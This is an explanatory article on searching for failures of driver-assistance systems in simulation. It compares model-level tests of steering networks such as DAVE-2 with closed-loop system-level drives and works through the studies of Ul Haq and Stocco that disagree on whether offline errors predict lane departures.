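# Searching for failures of driver-assistance systems in simulation, and how system-level testing differs from model-level testing

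## What is a driver-assistance system, and what happens in a simulated test of one?

An advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) performs part of the driving, such as steering within a lane or braking before a collision, while a human driver supervises and remains responsible. Developers search for failures of these systems mostly in simulation. A search algorithm proposes a driving situation, a simulator runs it with the assistance system controlling a virtual car, and the algorithm uses the result to help choose the next situation. Each test is a drive lasting seconds or minutes, which is slow compared with a single neural network prediction, so developers have to decide how to divide computation between choosing tests and running them.

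The two examples used here are lane keeping, which steers the car so that it stays in its lane, and automated emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when a collision with a vehicle or a pedestrian is close. AEB is now ordinary equipment. According to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), an announcement from IIHS, the American insurers' crash-testing institute, 20 carmakers have met a pledge to fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, published in November 2026, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, proposed giving large carmakers until September 2031 to meet a stricter standard, under which AEB must activate at speeds of up to 90 miles per hour. Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that current systems have trouble avoiding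 contact at high speed and in low light.

How much of the driving a car does is usually rated on a scale from the standards body SAE International, which runs from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). A car with only lane centring is at Level 1, as is one with only adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead. A car that does both at once is at Level 2. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a chart of the levels for the general public, states that the driver "must constantly supervise" every feature up to and including Level 2. At these levels, the driver counts as driving even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. From Level 3 upward, the person in the driver's seat is not driving while the feature is on, but at Level 3 they must take over when the feature requests it.

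PAVE lists AEB as a Level 0 feature, but SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes it from the scale because it intervenes only briefly and does not perform any of the driving on a sustained basis. The SAE document also excludes lane-keeping assistance that only corrects the car occasionally. For testing, the exact level matters less than the fact that a human driver is supposed to be watching.

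Strictly, an "automated driving system" (ADS) is a system at Levels 3 to 5, but many papers on testing also use the term for driver assistance. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does so deliberately because many testing techniques work the same way at every level. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, follows the same usage. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges that assistance systems and Level 3 to 5 systems usually have very different architectures, but pools them because testers so often treat the system as a black box, supplying a traffic situation and observing how the car drives. Pooling them seems reasonable for comparing search methods but less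 so for drawing conclusions about safety, because a Level 2 car has a driver who may catch the error and a driverless taxi has none. The simulated tests in this literature mostly leave the driver out, so they measure how the system behaves before anyone steps in.

### One network or a chain of modules

The simplest driving system to study is a single neural network that turns a camera image into a steering command, a design called end-to-end. The best-known example is Nvidia's DAVE-2, described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016). It takes one image from a forward-facing camera and outputs one number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. Using 1/r avoids an infinite value on a straight road, where 1/r is zero. Negative values are left turns and positive values are right turns. The network has nine layers and about 250,000 parameters.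 Training adjusts those parameters to reduce the mean squared difference between the network's command and the command a human driver gave at the same moment.

A network trained only on images of good human driving, taken from a well-centred car, has no examples of how to get back to the centre, so the car slowly drifts off the road. Bojarski and colleagues therefore added artificially shifted and rotated images, each paired with a steering command that would return the car to the correct position within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the finished system steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. By 2019 DAVE-2 was the basis for most end-to-end approaches, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019), and it is still a test subject in Stocco's lecture slides, *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). It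 probably remains in use partly because it is small enough for a university group to train and run cheaply. Researchers can also test the network by itself on recorded images, without a car.

Most larger systems are modular. Tang and colleagues describe a typical design in which sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) collect data, a perception module extracts lanes and obstacles from it, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) describes a small example. A neural network labels every pixel of the camera image as road, sidewalk, lane marking, moving object or something else. A rule-based planner then switches among five states, including an emergency stop for hazards, and a conventional feedback controller operates the pedals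 and steering.

If a modular car fails to brake for a pedestrian, an engineer can check whether the perception module detected the pedestrian. This check isn't possible with DAVE-2 because, as Bojarski and colleagues note, one cannot cleanly separate the part of the network that extracts features from the part that steers. A tester who looks only at the car's movements can use the same procedure for both designs.

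### Why road driving does not supply enough danger

Serious failures are rare per mile, so finding them by driving takes many miles. Potter (2026), in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, gives the official US estimate for the first half of 2026 as 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or one death in about 98 million miles. Suppose a developer wants to show that a new system does no worse. If deaths occur independently at a rate λ per mile, the probability of seeing none in m miles is e^(−λm). At the national rate, this probability falls to 0.05 when m ≈ 3/λ, so the fleet must drive roughly 294 million miles without a death to exclude that rate with 95% confidence.

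Showing an improvement takes much longer. Zhong and colleagues cite a figure of more than 11 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that a system is 20% safer than an average human driver. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock estimated a range of hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. Existing test fleets would need tens of years, and in some cases hundreds, to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence of safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

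These calculations are for vehicles that drive themselves, and they are only a rough guide for an ADAS. Drifting out of a lane is much more common than a fatal crash, so a developer can expect to see some drifting on the road. But the supervising driver will correct some of it before it shows up as anything worse, which makes the record harder to interpret. Lambertenghi and colleagues add two difficulties that apply at any level of automation. A software change can require the developer to gather evidence again, and road testing exposes other people to the failures the tests are meant to find. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also point to situations that cannot be tested on the road at all, such as a child running into the road ahead of the car.

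Recordings of ordinary traffic are of limited use for testing because they contain few safety-critical events. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, borrow the phrase "curse of rarity" for this problem. In a simulator, the tester can start a few seconds before a dangerous event and run the test again with a change, such as a pedestrian walking slightly faster.

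Four simulators recur in the research on this subject:

- CARLA is an open-source simulator of urban driving, built on the Unreal game engine, with control over weather, traffic and sensors.
- BeamNG.tech combines photo-realistic scenes with soft-body physics, meaning that it models vehicles as bodies that can bend and deform. Researchers often use it for lane keeping.
- Udacity's simulator comes from an online-education company's course on self-driving cars and mostly serves for tests of end-to-end networks such as DAVE-2.
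- PreScan is a commercial simulator for driver assistance, on which researchers ran several of the early search-based tests of AEB and collision warning.

None of them reproduces a real road exactly, and a failure in one may not recur in another.

### One test from start to finish

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, ran a simple emergency-braking test in the CARLA simulator. A car drives along a straight road and a pedestrian crosses in front of it. The car is the ego vehicle, the testers' term for the vehicle that the system under test drives. That system was Autoware Mini, a complete modular driving stack that also drives an experimental Lexus at the University of Tartu. "Emergency braking" therefore refers to the situation, not to a product that a carmaker sells.

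A scenario describes the road, traffic, weather and starting conditions for one simulated test. Zhong and colleagues distinguish three levels of precision. A functional scenario is written only in words, such as "A pedestrian crosses in front of the car." A logical scenario adds parameters with permitted ranges, which in this test are the ego vehicle's target speed, the distance at which the pedestrian sets off, and the pedestrian's walking speed. A concrete scenario gives each parameter one exact value, which the simulator needs to run the test. In lane-keeping tests, the parameters usually describe the road. The BeamNG.tech tests in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics* (2026), for instance, use a series of points along the centre of the lane.

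The test then goes as follows.

1. The test program sets the parameters, let us say to a speed of 50 km/h, a trigger distance of 30 metres and a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second. The simulator places the car and the pedestrian on the map.
2. The simulator computes what the car's sensors would register at that instant. For DAVE-2 this would be a camera frame. Autoware Mini detected obstacles from simulated lidar.
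3. The system under test processes this input and returns a command for steering, throttle and brake.
4. The physics engine applies the command for one short time step and works out the car's new position and speed. The pedestrian moves as well. Sorokin and colleagues used steps of 0.15 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2.1 metres.
5. The simulator produces the next frame from the car's new position, and the cycle repeats until the scenario ends.
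6. An evaluation program takes the recorded trace of positions and speeds and judges the drive.

Let s(t) be the state of the simulated world at step t, o(t) the sensor input and a(t) the driving system's command. The simulator computes o(t) from s(t), the driving system computes a(t) from o(t), and the physics engine computes s(t+1) from s(t) and a(t). The next input, o(t+1), therefore depends on the last command, which makes the set-up a closed loop. If DAVE-2 steers a little too far to the left, the next image shows the road from a little further left, so the network's error affects its own next input. A sequence of recorded images lacks this feedback, because the next image is the same whatever the network outputs.

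Recordings can be used for closed-loop testing, up to a point. Before their road tests, Bojarski and colleagues took video from a car driven by a human and distorted each frame to approximate the view from where DAVE-2 would have steered. When the virtual car strayed more than one metre from the centre of the lane, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back. They counted each intervention as six seconds and reported the remaining share of the time as "autonomy", so ten interventions in 600 seconds gave 90%. This method works close to the recorded path, but Zhong and colleagues point out that simulations from recorded data quickly become unrealistic once the virtual car leaves that path. A simulator that renders its scenes from a three-dimensional model does not have this limitation.

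The oracle is the rule that decides whether a test passes or fails. In the emergency-braking test, the drive fails if the distance to the pedestrian falls below 1 (presumably in metres) while the car is still moving. If the pedestrian comes that close only after the car has stopped, the drive passes. Sorokin and colleagues also tested a slower car cutting in from the next lane. There the oracle used time to collision, the time left before impact if both cars continue as they are, and counted anything below half a second as a failure. Such thresholds are partly a matter of judgement. With a limit of two metres for the pedestrian, more drives might fail even if the car drove the same way, so the number of failures in a study means little without the rule used to count them.

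An oracle gives the same verdict to a car that stops six metres short of the pedestrian and to one that misses by 1.3 metres. A fitness function distinguishes the two drives by scoring how close each came to failure. Here the scoring uses the smallest distance between car and pedestrian and a second measure based on the car's speed. The 1.3-metre drive gets the more critical score, and a search algorithm can use that drive's three parameter values as the starting point for the next scenarios. Testers who pick scenarios at random don't need a fitness function.

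## How does testing the whole system differ from testing its neural network alone?

The emergency-braking test evaluates a whole drive. Testers can test a neural network much more quickly without a car, by giving it a fixed set of inputs and comparing its outputs with known correct answers. This is called model-level or offline testing. In system-level or online testing, the network drives a simulated or real vehicle, and the tester judges how the vehicle behaves.

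For DAVE-2, a model-level test needs only road images and the steering command a human driver gave at the moment of each image. *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023) compares this to unit testing in ordinary software. Such a test can reveal faults in training, such as a badly chosen learning rate or unbalanced training data.

| | Model-level testing | System-level testing |
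|---|---|---|
| Input | Images with correct answers, fixed in advance | A whole scenario, with new images as the car moves |
| State | None: an output has no effect on later inputs | Position, heading and speed carry over from step to step |
| Oracle | Prediction error above a threshold | A broken safety requirement, such as leaving the lane |
| Meaning of a failure | The network disagrees with the correct answers | The vehicle did something unsafe |
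| Cost | Low, with no simulator or vehicle | High, with a full drive for every test |

"State" here refers to the test, not the network. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested a steering network named Chauffeur, which has a kind of memory because it takes the previous 100 images into account. But in an offline test, those images still come from someone else's driving.

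Testers can also test a single module of a modular system separately. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) ran Autoware Mini's perception module on recorded lidar data that they had altered, for example with artificial fog, and counted how many of its original detections remained. Nothing brakes or steers in such a test, so it cannot show whether a missed vehicle would lead to a collision.

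### How each level measures failure

Let a recorded drive d consist of n images. For image xᵢ, the network outputs the steering angle f(xᵢ) and the correct angle is yᵢ. The mean absolute error is

MAE(d) = (1/n) Σᵢ |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|

and the test fails if MAE(d) ≥ ε, a threshold that the tester chooses. Ul Haq and colleagues set ε at 2.5°. This is the angle of the front wheels relative to the car, not the angle of the steering wheel. Their networks output a number between −1 and 1, which they read as −25° to 25°, so the threshold is 0.1 on the network's own scale.

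At system level, let eⱼ be the car's distance from the centre of the lane at time step j. For a scenario s that lasts m steps, the maximum distance from the centre of the lane is

MDCL(s) = max |eⱼ|, for j = 1 to m.

Ul Haq and colleagues cap this distance at 1.5 metres, at which point they count the car as out of its lane. They then divide the distance by 1.5 and treat a result of 0.7 or more as a failure, which corresponds to a distance of about one metre or more.

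An average error can hide a brief, serious failure that the maximum error would reveal. Suppose a network makes no error on 570 images and is 15° off on another 30 consecutive images. Its MAE is only 0.75°, which would comfortably pass. At 20 images per second, though, those 30 images cover 1.5 seconds of driving, long enough to leave the road. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) points out that recorded driving is almost entirely uneventful, which makes such masking likely. It also notes that errors of equal size can have very different consequences. For example, drifting right is more dangerous than drifting left when the left lane is empty and the right lane is occupied.

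Besides distance from the lane centre, system-level measures include the CARLA driving score, which is used for longer urban routes. It multiplies the percentage of each route completed by a penalty factor for collisions, red-light violations and other infractions, then averages the results over all routes. A car that stops halfway along a route without breaking any rule gets half the full score for that route.

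### A small error that takes the car out of its lane

Take a car with a wheelbase (the distance between its axles) of 2.7 metres, driving along the centre of a straight lane at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. Its steering is 0.5° too far to the left and nothing corrects it. The bicycle model, which replaces the four wheels with one at the front and one at the back, is enough to work out what happens. *Safety and progress proofs for a reactive planner and controller* (2021) gives its equation for the heading θ as

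dθ/dt = (v/L) tan δ

where v is the speed, L the wheelbase and δ the steering angle. With these numbers, the heading turns by (20/2.7) × tan 0.5° ≈ 0.065 radians, or 3.7°, every second. The car's sideways speed is v sin θ, which is close to vθ for small angles. Because θ grows steadily, the sideways distance grows with the square of time:

y(t) ≈ ½ v (dθ/dt) t² ≈ 0.65 t² metres.

With a constant steering error of 0.5°, the car is 0.65 metres off centre after one second and 1.5 metres off after about 1.5 seconds and 30 metres of road. That error is one fifth of the model-level threshold. Stocco's slides illustrate model-level testing with an error of 0.02, which is 0.5° on the ±25° scale.

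Under the same equations, the 2.5° threshold seems too generous for steering errors that persist, even at the low speed Ul Haq and colleagues assumed. They looked for the steering error that would take a car one metre off centre at 30 km/h in 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time. The car covers 22.5 metres in that time, and 22.5 × tan 2.5° is about one metre. That calculation fits a car travelling in a straight line 2.5° away from the lane direction. But if the front wheels stay turned by 2.5°, the car follows a curve, and with a 2.7-metre wheelbase it ends up about four metres off centre. A steering error of roughly 0.6° would be enough to move it one metre.

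The drift calculation assumes constant speed, front wheels that reach their new angle instantly, and tyres that do not slip. Without slip, the car's path depends only on its steering angle and wheelbase. According to *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models* (2026), this misses the tendency of real cars to turn more or less sharply depending on speed. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) treats the no-slip model as valid for sideways accelerations below 0.5μg, where μ is the road's friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. On a dry road with μ near 1, this limit is about 4.9 m/s². The drifting car reaches only 1.3 m/s², so slip probably makes little difference here.

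The assumption that nothing corrects the error matters far more. A good lane-keeping network steers back when the camera shows the car off centre. Suppose it adds 1° of correction for every metre of offset. At half a metre, the correction cancels the 0.5° bias, and the car can settle there without leaving the lane. Another network may locate the lane incorrectly and never steer back. Both networks could have the same 0.5° error on every image taken from the lane centre, and an offline test on those images would not distinguish them.

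Ul Haq and colleagues show a scenario in which a trained network's offline error stayed below 1° on every image, but the car went more than 1.5 metres off centre when the network drove it.

### A larger error that causes no drift

If the error is 3° but changes sign every tenth of a second, the MAE is still 3°, so the network fails the model-level test. On the road, the car's heading changes by about 2.2° before the error reverses. If the heading swings evenly, 1.1° to either side of the lane direction, the car weaves by about two centimetres and has no net drift.

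This result depends on how the car starts. If it begins parallel to the lane and the first error lasts a tenth of a second, its heading swings between 0° and 2.2° to one side, and the car drifts at nearly 0.4 m/s until something corrects it. The bicycle model is also less accurate in this example, since steering 3° at 20 m/s implies a sideways acceleration of 7.8 m/s². Real tyres would slip and the steering would lag, so two centimetres is probably an overestimate.

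Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, draw the same contrast between noise, which may only make a car oscillate slightly, and a lasting bias to one side, which ends in a crash. They propose an offline measure that adds up the errors with their signs before taking the absolute value:

(1/|V|) Σᵢ |Σₜ (aᵢ₊ₜ − âᵢ₊ₜ) vᵢ₊ₜ|, for t = 0 to T.

Here a is the driver's steering angle, â the network's, v the speed and |V| the number of images. Over 15 images, at ten images per second, the errors sum to 7.5° for the constant 0.5° bias and 3° for the alternating error, before multiplying by speed. The bias now correctly counts as worse, although the measure is still offline.

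Lambertenghi and colleagues saw something similar in road tests, where they altered the camera images of a Volkswagen Passat while a network steered it. Histogram equalisation, which redistributes the brightness in an image, caused the most jittery steering of any alteration, yet the car completed its route at the highest severity.

### Why the correct answer is hard to define off the reference path

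Even on a recorded drive, an image usually has no single correct steering angle, because a car can safely tolerate small variations, as Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) observe in *DeepTest*. In a closed loop, where the network steers the car, judging each prediction is harder because no human driver has supplied steering angles for the positions the car reaches. Stocco and colleagues call the individual prediction errors "uncomputable" in this setting.

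Ul Haq and colleagues had the simulator's own autopilot, which has full information about the road, drive each scenario, and used its steering angles as labels. These labels fit the images from the autopilot's drive but may be wrong for images from the network's drive. If the autopilot enters a bend in the centre of the lane and the network's car enters it a metre too far left, copying the autopilot's steering would leave the network's car about a metre left of centre. If the network steers back towards the centre, its steering is correct but differs from the label. Stocco and colleagues object that the images from the two drives are likely to differ most just before a failure, when accurate labels matter most.

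A tester could instead ask what a good driver would do from the displaced position, but the answer depends on how quickly the car should return. Bojarski and colleagues labelled their shifted training images with steering that would return the car in two seconds, and another recovery time would have given different labels. A car travelling at 10 m/s, parallel to the lane and one metre off centre, can return by steering one way for half the time and the other way for the rest. The bicycle model gives a steering angle of about 1.5° for a two-second return and 0.4° for a four-second return. Either would be ordinary driving, but a tester who treated one as correct would measure an error of more than 1° in the other.

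Stocco and colleagues instead compared each image from shortly before a failure with training images from the same part of the track. They found the one that looked most similar and used the human driver's steering angle from that image as the label. The training data included some deliberately poor driving near the edge of the track, which improves the chance of a close match, but the label's accuracy still depends on how well the images match.

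A system-level oracle for lane keeping needs the car's position and the edges of the lane, which a simulator can supply, but no steering label.

### Early image-based test generators

The first well-known tools for generating tests of driving networks appeared in 2017 and 2018 and worked at model level. They are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what changes when the network controls the car.

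*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) avoids the need for labels by giving the same image to several networks with the same task. If one steers left and the others steer right, at least one is likely to be wrong. DeepXplore starts with an ordinary image, calculates how each pixel affects the outputs, and changes the pixels step by step to make the networks disagree. It also tries to increase neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate above a set threshold. On average, it found a failing input within a second on a laptop. In one case, the steering network DAVE-2 steered left for a road image but right, towards a guardrail, for a slightly darker version.

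DeepTest alters images in ways that resemble real conditions, such as fog, rain, blur and changes in brightness, and keeps the combinations that increase neuron coverage. Its oracle is a metamorphic relation, a rule about how outputs for related inputs should compare. Adding fog to an image, for instance, should not change the steering much. An altered image passes if

(ŷᵢ − θᵢ)² ≤ λ × MSE

where ŷᵢ is the human label, θᵢ is the network's output for the altered image and MSE is its mean squared error on the original images. A small λ produces false alarms and a large one misses real errors. Tian and colleagues found thousands of violations in three networks. Their case for using neuron coverage as guidance is weaker, since its rank correlation with steering angle was 0.78 for one network but only about −0.1 for the other two. *DeepRoad* (2018) also used metamorphic relations, with driving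 images from a generative network.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) argue in *Mind the Gap!* that failures of this kind hardly represent those of a vehicle, because each driving decision influences later ones. In the 20 m/s example, an altered image that makes the network steer 3° wrong for a thirtieth of a second changes the car's heading by about 0.7°, and the network can recover when it receives the next normal image. Errors force the car out of its lane only if they persist and mostly point the same way. The tester cannot prepare the necessary images in advance because they depend on the path the car takes.

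DeepXplore can calculate how pixels affect a network's output, but a lane departure also depends on the renderer and the physics engine, and ordinary driving simulators do not provide the derivatives needed to trace the departure back to the pixels. DeepTest's alterations are easier to transfer to simulation, since a tester can add fog to every frame, but the comparison with the original images is hard to preserve because a car driving in fog and a car driving in clear weather soon reach different positions and record different scenes.

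Later tools apply the alterations during the drive and evaluate the driving. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) introduces a library that does this in two simulators, and *PerturbationDrive* (2026) describes effects such as rain and smoke that stay consistent from one frame to the next. On a real car, each alteration must finish before the next frame arrives. In their road tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues allowed 33 milliseconds for a camera image and 200 for a lidar scan. Most camera alterations were fast enough, but one existing model of snowfall took about 35 seconds per lidar scan. A simulator can pause until the computation finishes, so the test is still possible but takes longer.

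## Do errors of the network alone predict failures of the whole system?

If large errors on recorded images reliably predicted lane departures, a tester could run the model-level test first, which needs less computation, and simulate only the scenarios that looked doubtful. Two research groups examined this with some of the same steering networks and reached opposite conclusions. Ul Haq and colleagues found that model-level testing missed most of the failures that occurred when the networks drove. Stocco and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different design and found that the two levels agreed in 83% to 100% of cases. The groups measured the errors on different images, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

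### Most failing drives passed the model-level test

Ul Haq and colleagues published a first version in 2020, with two networks and 50 scenarios. The 2021 version added a third network and used more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours to run in the PreScan simulator. The networks, called Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, came from Udacity's public 2016 competition and had learned to steer from 33,808 images of real driving.

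The networks had been trained on real images, so the group first checked whether simulated images were a fair test. They generated 100 simulated drives and, for 92 of them, found a stretch of real video with similar steering. They then compared each network's average error on the simulated drive with its average error on the matching video. The two errors differed by less than 2.5° in about 96% of pairs for Autumn and 97% for Komanda, but in only 66% for Chauffeur, which did worse on simulated images.

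The main comparison used 90 scenarios, chosen so that every pair of values of 32 road, weather and vehicle attributes appeared at least once. In each scenario, the group tested the network on images from the autopilot's drive, then let the network drive. The thresholds were again an average error of 2.5° and about a metre off centre.

| Network | Both pass | Only the model-level test fails | Only the drive fails | Both fail | Disagreement |
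|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 1 | 40 | 36 | 46% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 0 | 57 | 15 | 63% |
| Komanda | 13 | 1 | 53 | 23 | 60% |

Across the three networks, 224 of 270 drives failed, and the model-level test caught 74 of those failures, about a third. The rank correlation between a network's average error and the car's greatest distance from the lane centre was below 0.5 for all three.

Ul Haq and colleagues also write that large prediction errors always led to severe violations. Their table has two exceptions, though both are close to the threshold. Komanda's car reached 0.695 on the scale where 0.7 counts as a failure, which they attribute to a short road that ended before the car could drift further. A bigger problem for the claim is that 83% of all drives failed, so an alarm raised at random would have been right 83% of the time. Large errors correctly predicted failure in 74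 of 76 cases, or 97%, so they are informative, but less so than "always" suggests.

Small errors by the network were weak evidence that the whole system would pass. Skipping the simulation of every scenario that passed the model-level test would have avoided 194 of the 270 drives (72%) but missed 150 of the 224 failures (67%). Skipping 72% of the drives at random would have missed about 72% of the failures. The reduction in simulation is also smaller than it looks, because the simulator had already rendered the autopilot's drive to produce the test images. A developer could, however, reuse those images for the next version of the network.

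The group then looked for conditions under which the two levels agree, since a tester could skip the simulator there. They used a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) to identify the attributes that mattered for each network, and a rule-learning algorithm to turn them into conditions. They then generated more scenarios for each rule until the 95% confidence interval for its estimated accuracy was about ±0.1. The best rule for agreement covered Chauffeur on straight roads surrounded by paved ground, and its estimated accuracy fell from 90% to 71% after the extra scenarios were added.

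Disagreement was easier to predict, at least for the Autumn network. Its model-level and system-level tests disagreed in 95% of scenarios with curved roads. For Chauffeur, curved roads weakly predicted agreement, because that network steered badly on curves in both kinds of test. A developer would therefore have to learn new rules for each network, which takes many simulated drives.

### Three objections and a radio-controlled car

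Stocco and colleagues replicated the 2020 version and objected to three parts of its design.

They objected that the preliminary check paired real and simulated drives by steering angle and ignored what the images showed. In one pair, the real image had solid lane lines, while the simulated one had a broken line and a shadow over the lane edge. They replaced this matching with CycleGAN, a neural network that translates images from one visual style to another, so that the real and simulated images showed the same scene. With the original pairs, Autumn's errors on real and simulated images differed with a large effect size in 30 of 31 sequences, and Chauffeur's in 13 of 31. With translated images, no sequence showed a large difference. This result further supports testing on simulated images, but it doesn't show whether the errors predict failures.

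To reduce the mismatch between the autopilot's labels and the network's own images, Stocco and colleagues took labels from similar-looking training images, which they found with SSIM, a measure of how alike two pictures are in structure. They also objected that averaging over an entire drive mixes the moments before a failure with a long stretch of normal driving, so they averaged over only the last three seconds, or 63 images, before the car left the track.

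They tested Autumn and Chauffeur on Donkey Car, a small radio-controlled car with a camera, and on a simulated copy of it. The physical track was 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, printed on a mat. All the networks could complete the track under normal conditions, so the researchers provoked failures by corrupting the camera images in 18 ways, such as noise, blur and fog. The car left the track in every corrupted run. One clean lap for each network in each environment provided 18 failure-free scenarios for comparison.

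| Network and car | Images used for the error | Failures missed, of 18 | False alarms, of 18 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, simulated | Whole drive | 11 | 0 | 69% |
| Chauffeur, simulated | Whole drive | 9 | 0 | 75% |
| Autumn, simulated | Last three seconds | 2 | 0 | 94% |
| Chauffeur, simulated | Last three seconds | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Autumn, physical | Last three seconds | 2 | 4 | 83% |
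| Chauffeur, physical | Last three seconds | 0 | 5 | 86% |

In the simulated car, the original method missed 20 of 36 failures and the revised method missed two. The revision changed both the labels and the averaging, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed.

The physical car produced nine false alarms in 36 failure-free scenarios. Stocco and colleagues examined Autumn's four false alarms and found differences in driving style. In one, the human driver corrected the car's course after a fast bend, while the network went straight. In another, the network turned into a bend a few frames before the human did. The car stayed on the track each time, which again shows the problem with treating only one steering angle as correct.

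A more serious weakness is that all the failing scenarios had corrupted images and all the failure-free ones had clean images, so a large error might partly reflect the corruption rather than the coming failure. Corrupted drives that stayed on the track would have separated the two explanations, but there were none. The 18 failure-free scenarios for each network also came from a single lap, so they are weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur on other roads.

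### Why the last three seconds change the verdict

In the earlier example of 600 images, an error of 15° on 30 of them gave an average error of only 0.75°. If those were the last 30 images before the car left the road, averaging over only the final three seconds of the same drive would give 7.5°, well above the 2.5° threshold.

However, the tester has to know when the car left the road to choose the last three seconds, and finding that out requires letting the network drive. The images in that window also exist only because the network steered the car off course, so a recording of a human who stayed in the lane doesn't contain them.

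In terms of probabilities, Stocco and colleagues estimated

P(large error just before the failure | the drive fails),

which was 89% to 100%. A tester who wants to skip a simulation needs

P(the drive fails | small error on images available beforehand)

to be close to zero. In the tables of Ul Haq and colleagues it was 150 out of 194, or 77%. The two figures do not contradict each other. Prediction errors usually do build up before a car leaves its lane, and errors measured on another driver's path are still a poor guide to whether it will.

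Checking every three-second window of a recorded drive and keeping the worst would catch short bursts of error that a long average hides, but it would also make false alarms more likely. Autumn's physical car raised an alarm in 4 of 18 failure-free scenarios. If each window had that chance independently, a safe 30-second drive with ten windows would raise at least one alarm 92% of the time. This figure is rough because neighbouring windows are not independent, but the tester would probably need a higher threshold and would then miss more failures. The recording would also still lack the images the network would see on its own path.

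The high agreement is more useful after a failure. An engineer can examine the seconds before the car left the road and see which images the network got wrong. Ul Haq and colleagues point out that model-level testing may also be enough for a system that only warns the driver, because its outputs do not steer the car and so cannot change what the camera records next.

### The same image alterations at both levels

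*Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* also compares the levels, using the PerturbationDrive library to apply the same alterations to stored images and to the camera feed during a drive. However, it tested a different network at each level. At model level, it tested SegFormer, which labels every pixel of an image as road, vehicle and so on. The score was the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 0 to 1. At system level, DAVE-2 drove ten roads at five intensities of each alteration, for a total of 50 drives per alteration.

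Artificial snow lowered SegFormer's overlap only from 0.66 to 0.64, but it cut DAVE-2's share of successful drives in the Udacity simulator from 100% to 30%. Impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark pixels over the image, lowered the overlap to 0.41, but DAVE-2 still completed 96% of its drives. Fourteen alterations lowered SegFormer's overlap by 0.02 or less, and with seven of them DAVE-2 failed more than a fifth of its Udacity drives.

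These results show that ranking alterations by their effect on a perception network would give a misleading order for a steering network. They do not measure how well one network's errors predict its own failures, because labelling pixels and steering are different tasks. The later tool paper, *PerturbationDrive*, ranks alterations by how much they degrade DAVE-2's driving in 2,450 simulated scenarios. The library can run the same alterations in both modes, so comparing them directly on a single network would take fairly little extra work.

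### Do the findings hold for newer driving models?

Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda are small networks that output a steering angle. Many current end-to-end models output a planned path for the next few seconds, which a separate controller follows. Researchers who work on end-to-end driving use the terms open-loop and closed-loop evaluation, which correspond to model-level and system-level testing.

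The agreement percentages above and the 71% ceiling on predicting agreement apply only to older networks, because the newer studies compare overall scores or success rates and do not report agreement for each scenario. The claim that large errors almost always mean failure is also based on the older networks, and the false alarms on the physical car weaken it. The opposite problem, where a model does well on recorded data but fails on the road, is well documented in current models.

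The traditional open-loop measure is displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the one the human drove. A system can score well on it without driving well. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which a simple network received only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road, and matched the best open-loop results on a standard dataset.

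NAVSIM, a benchmark from 2024, asks more of a plan. It takes a four-second plan made from one recorded moment and checks it against the map and the recorded traffic. Its score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

where NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. NC and DAC multiply everything else, so a violation of either can reduce the score to zero. The other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the plan does.

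Wang and colleagues collected published results for models tested both on recorded data and on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA. If displacement error predicted the driving score perfectly, the rank correlation between them would be −1, since smaller errors should mean better driving. They report a weak correlation of −0.36 for seven models, although the seven pairs they list give an even weaker one, about −0.14. The NAVSIM score did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 over eight models, but with so few models, a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.98.

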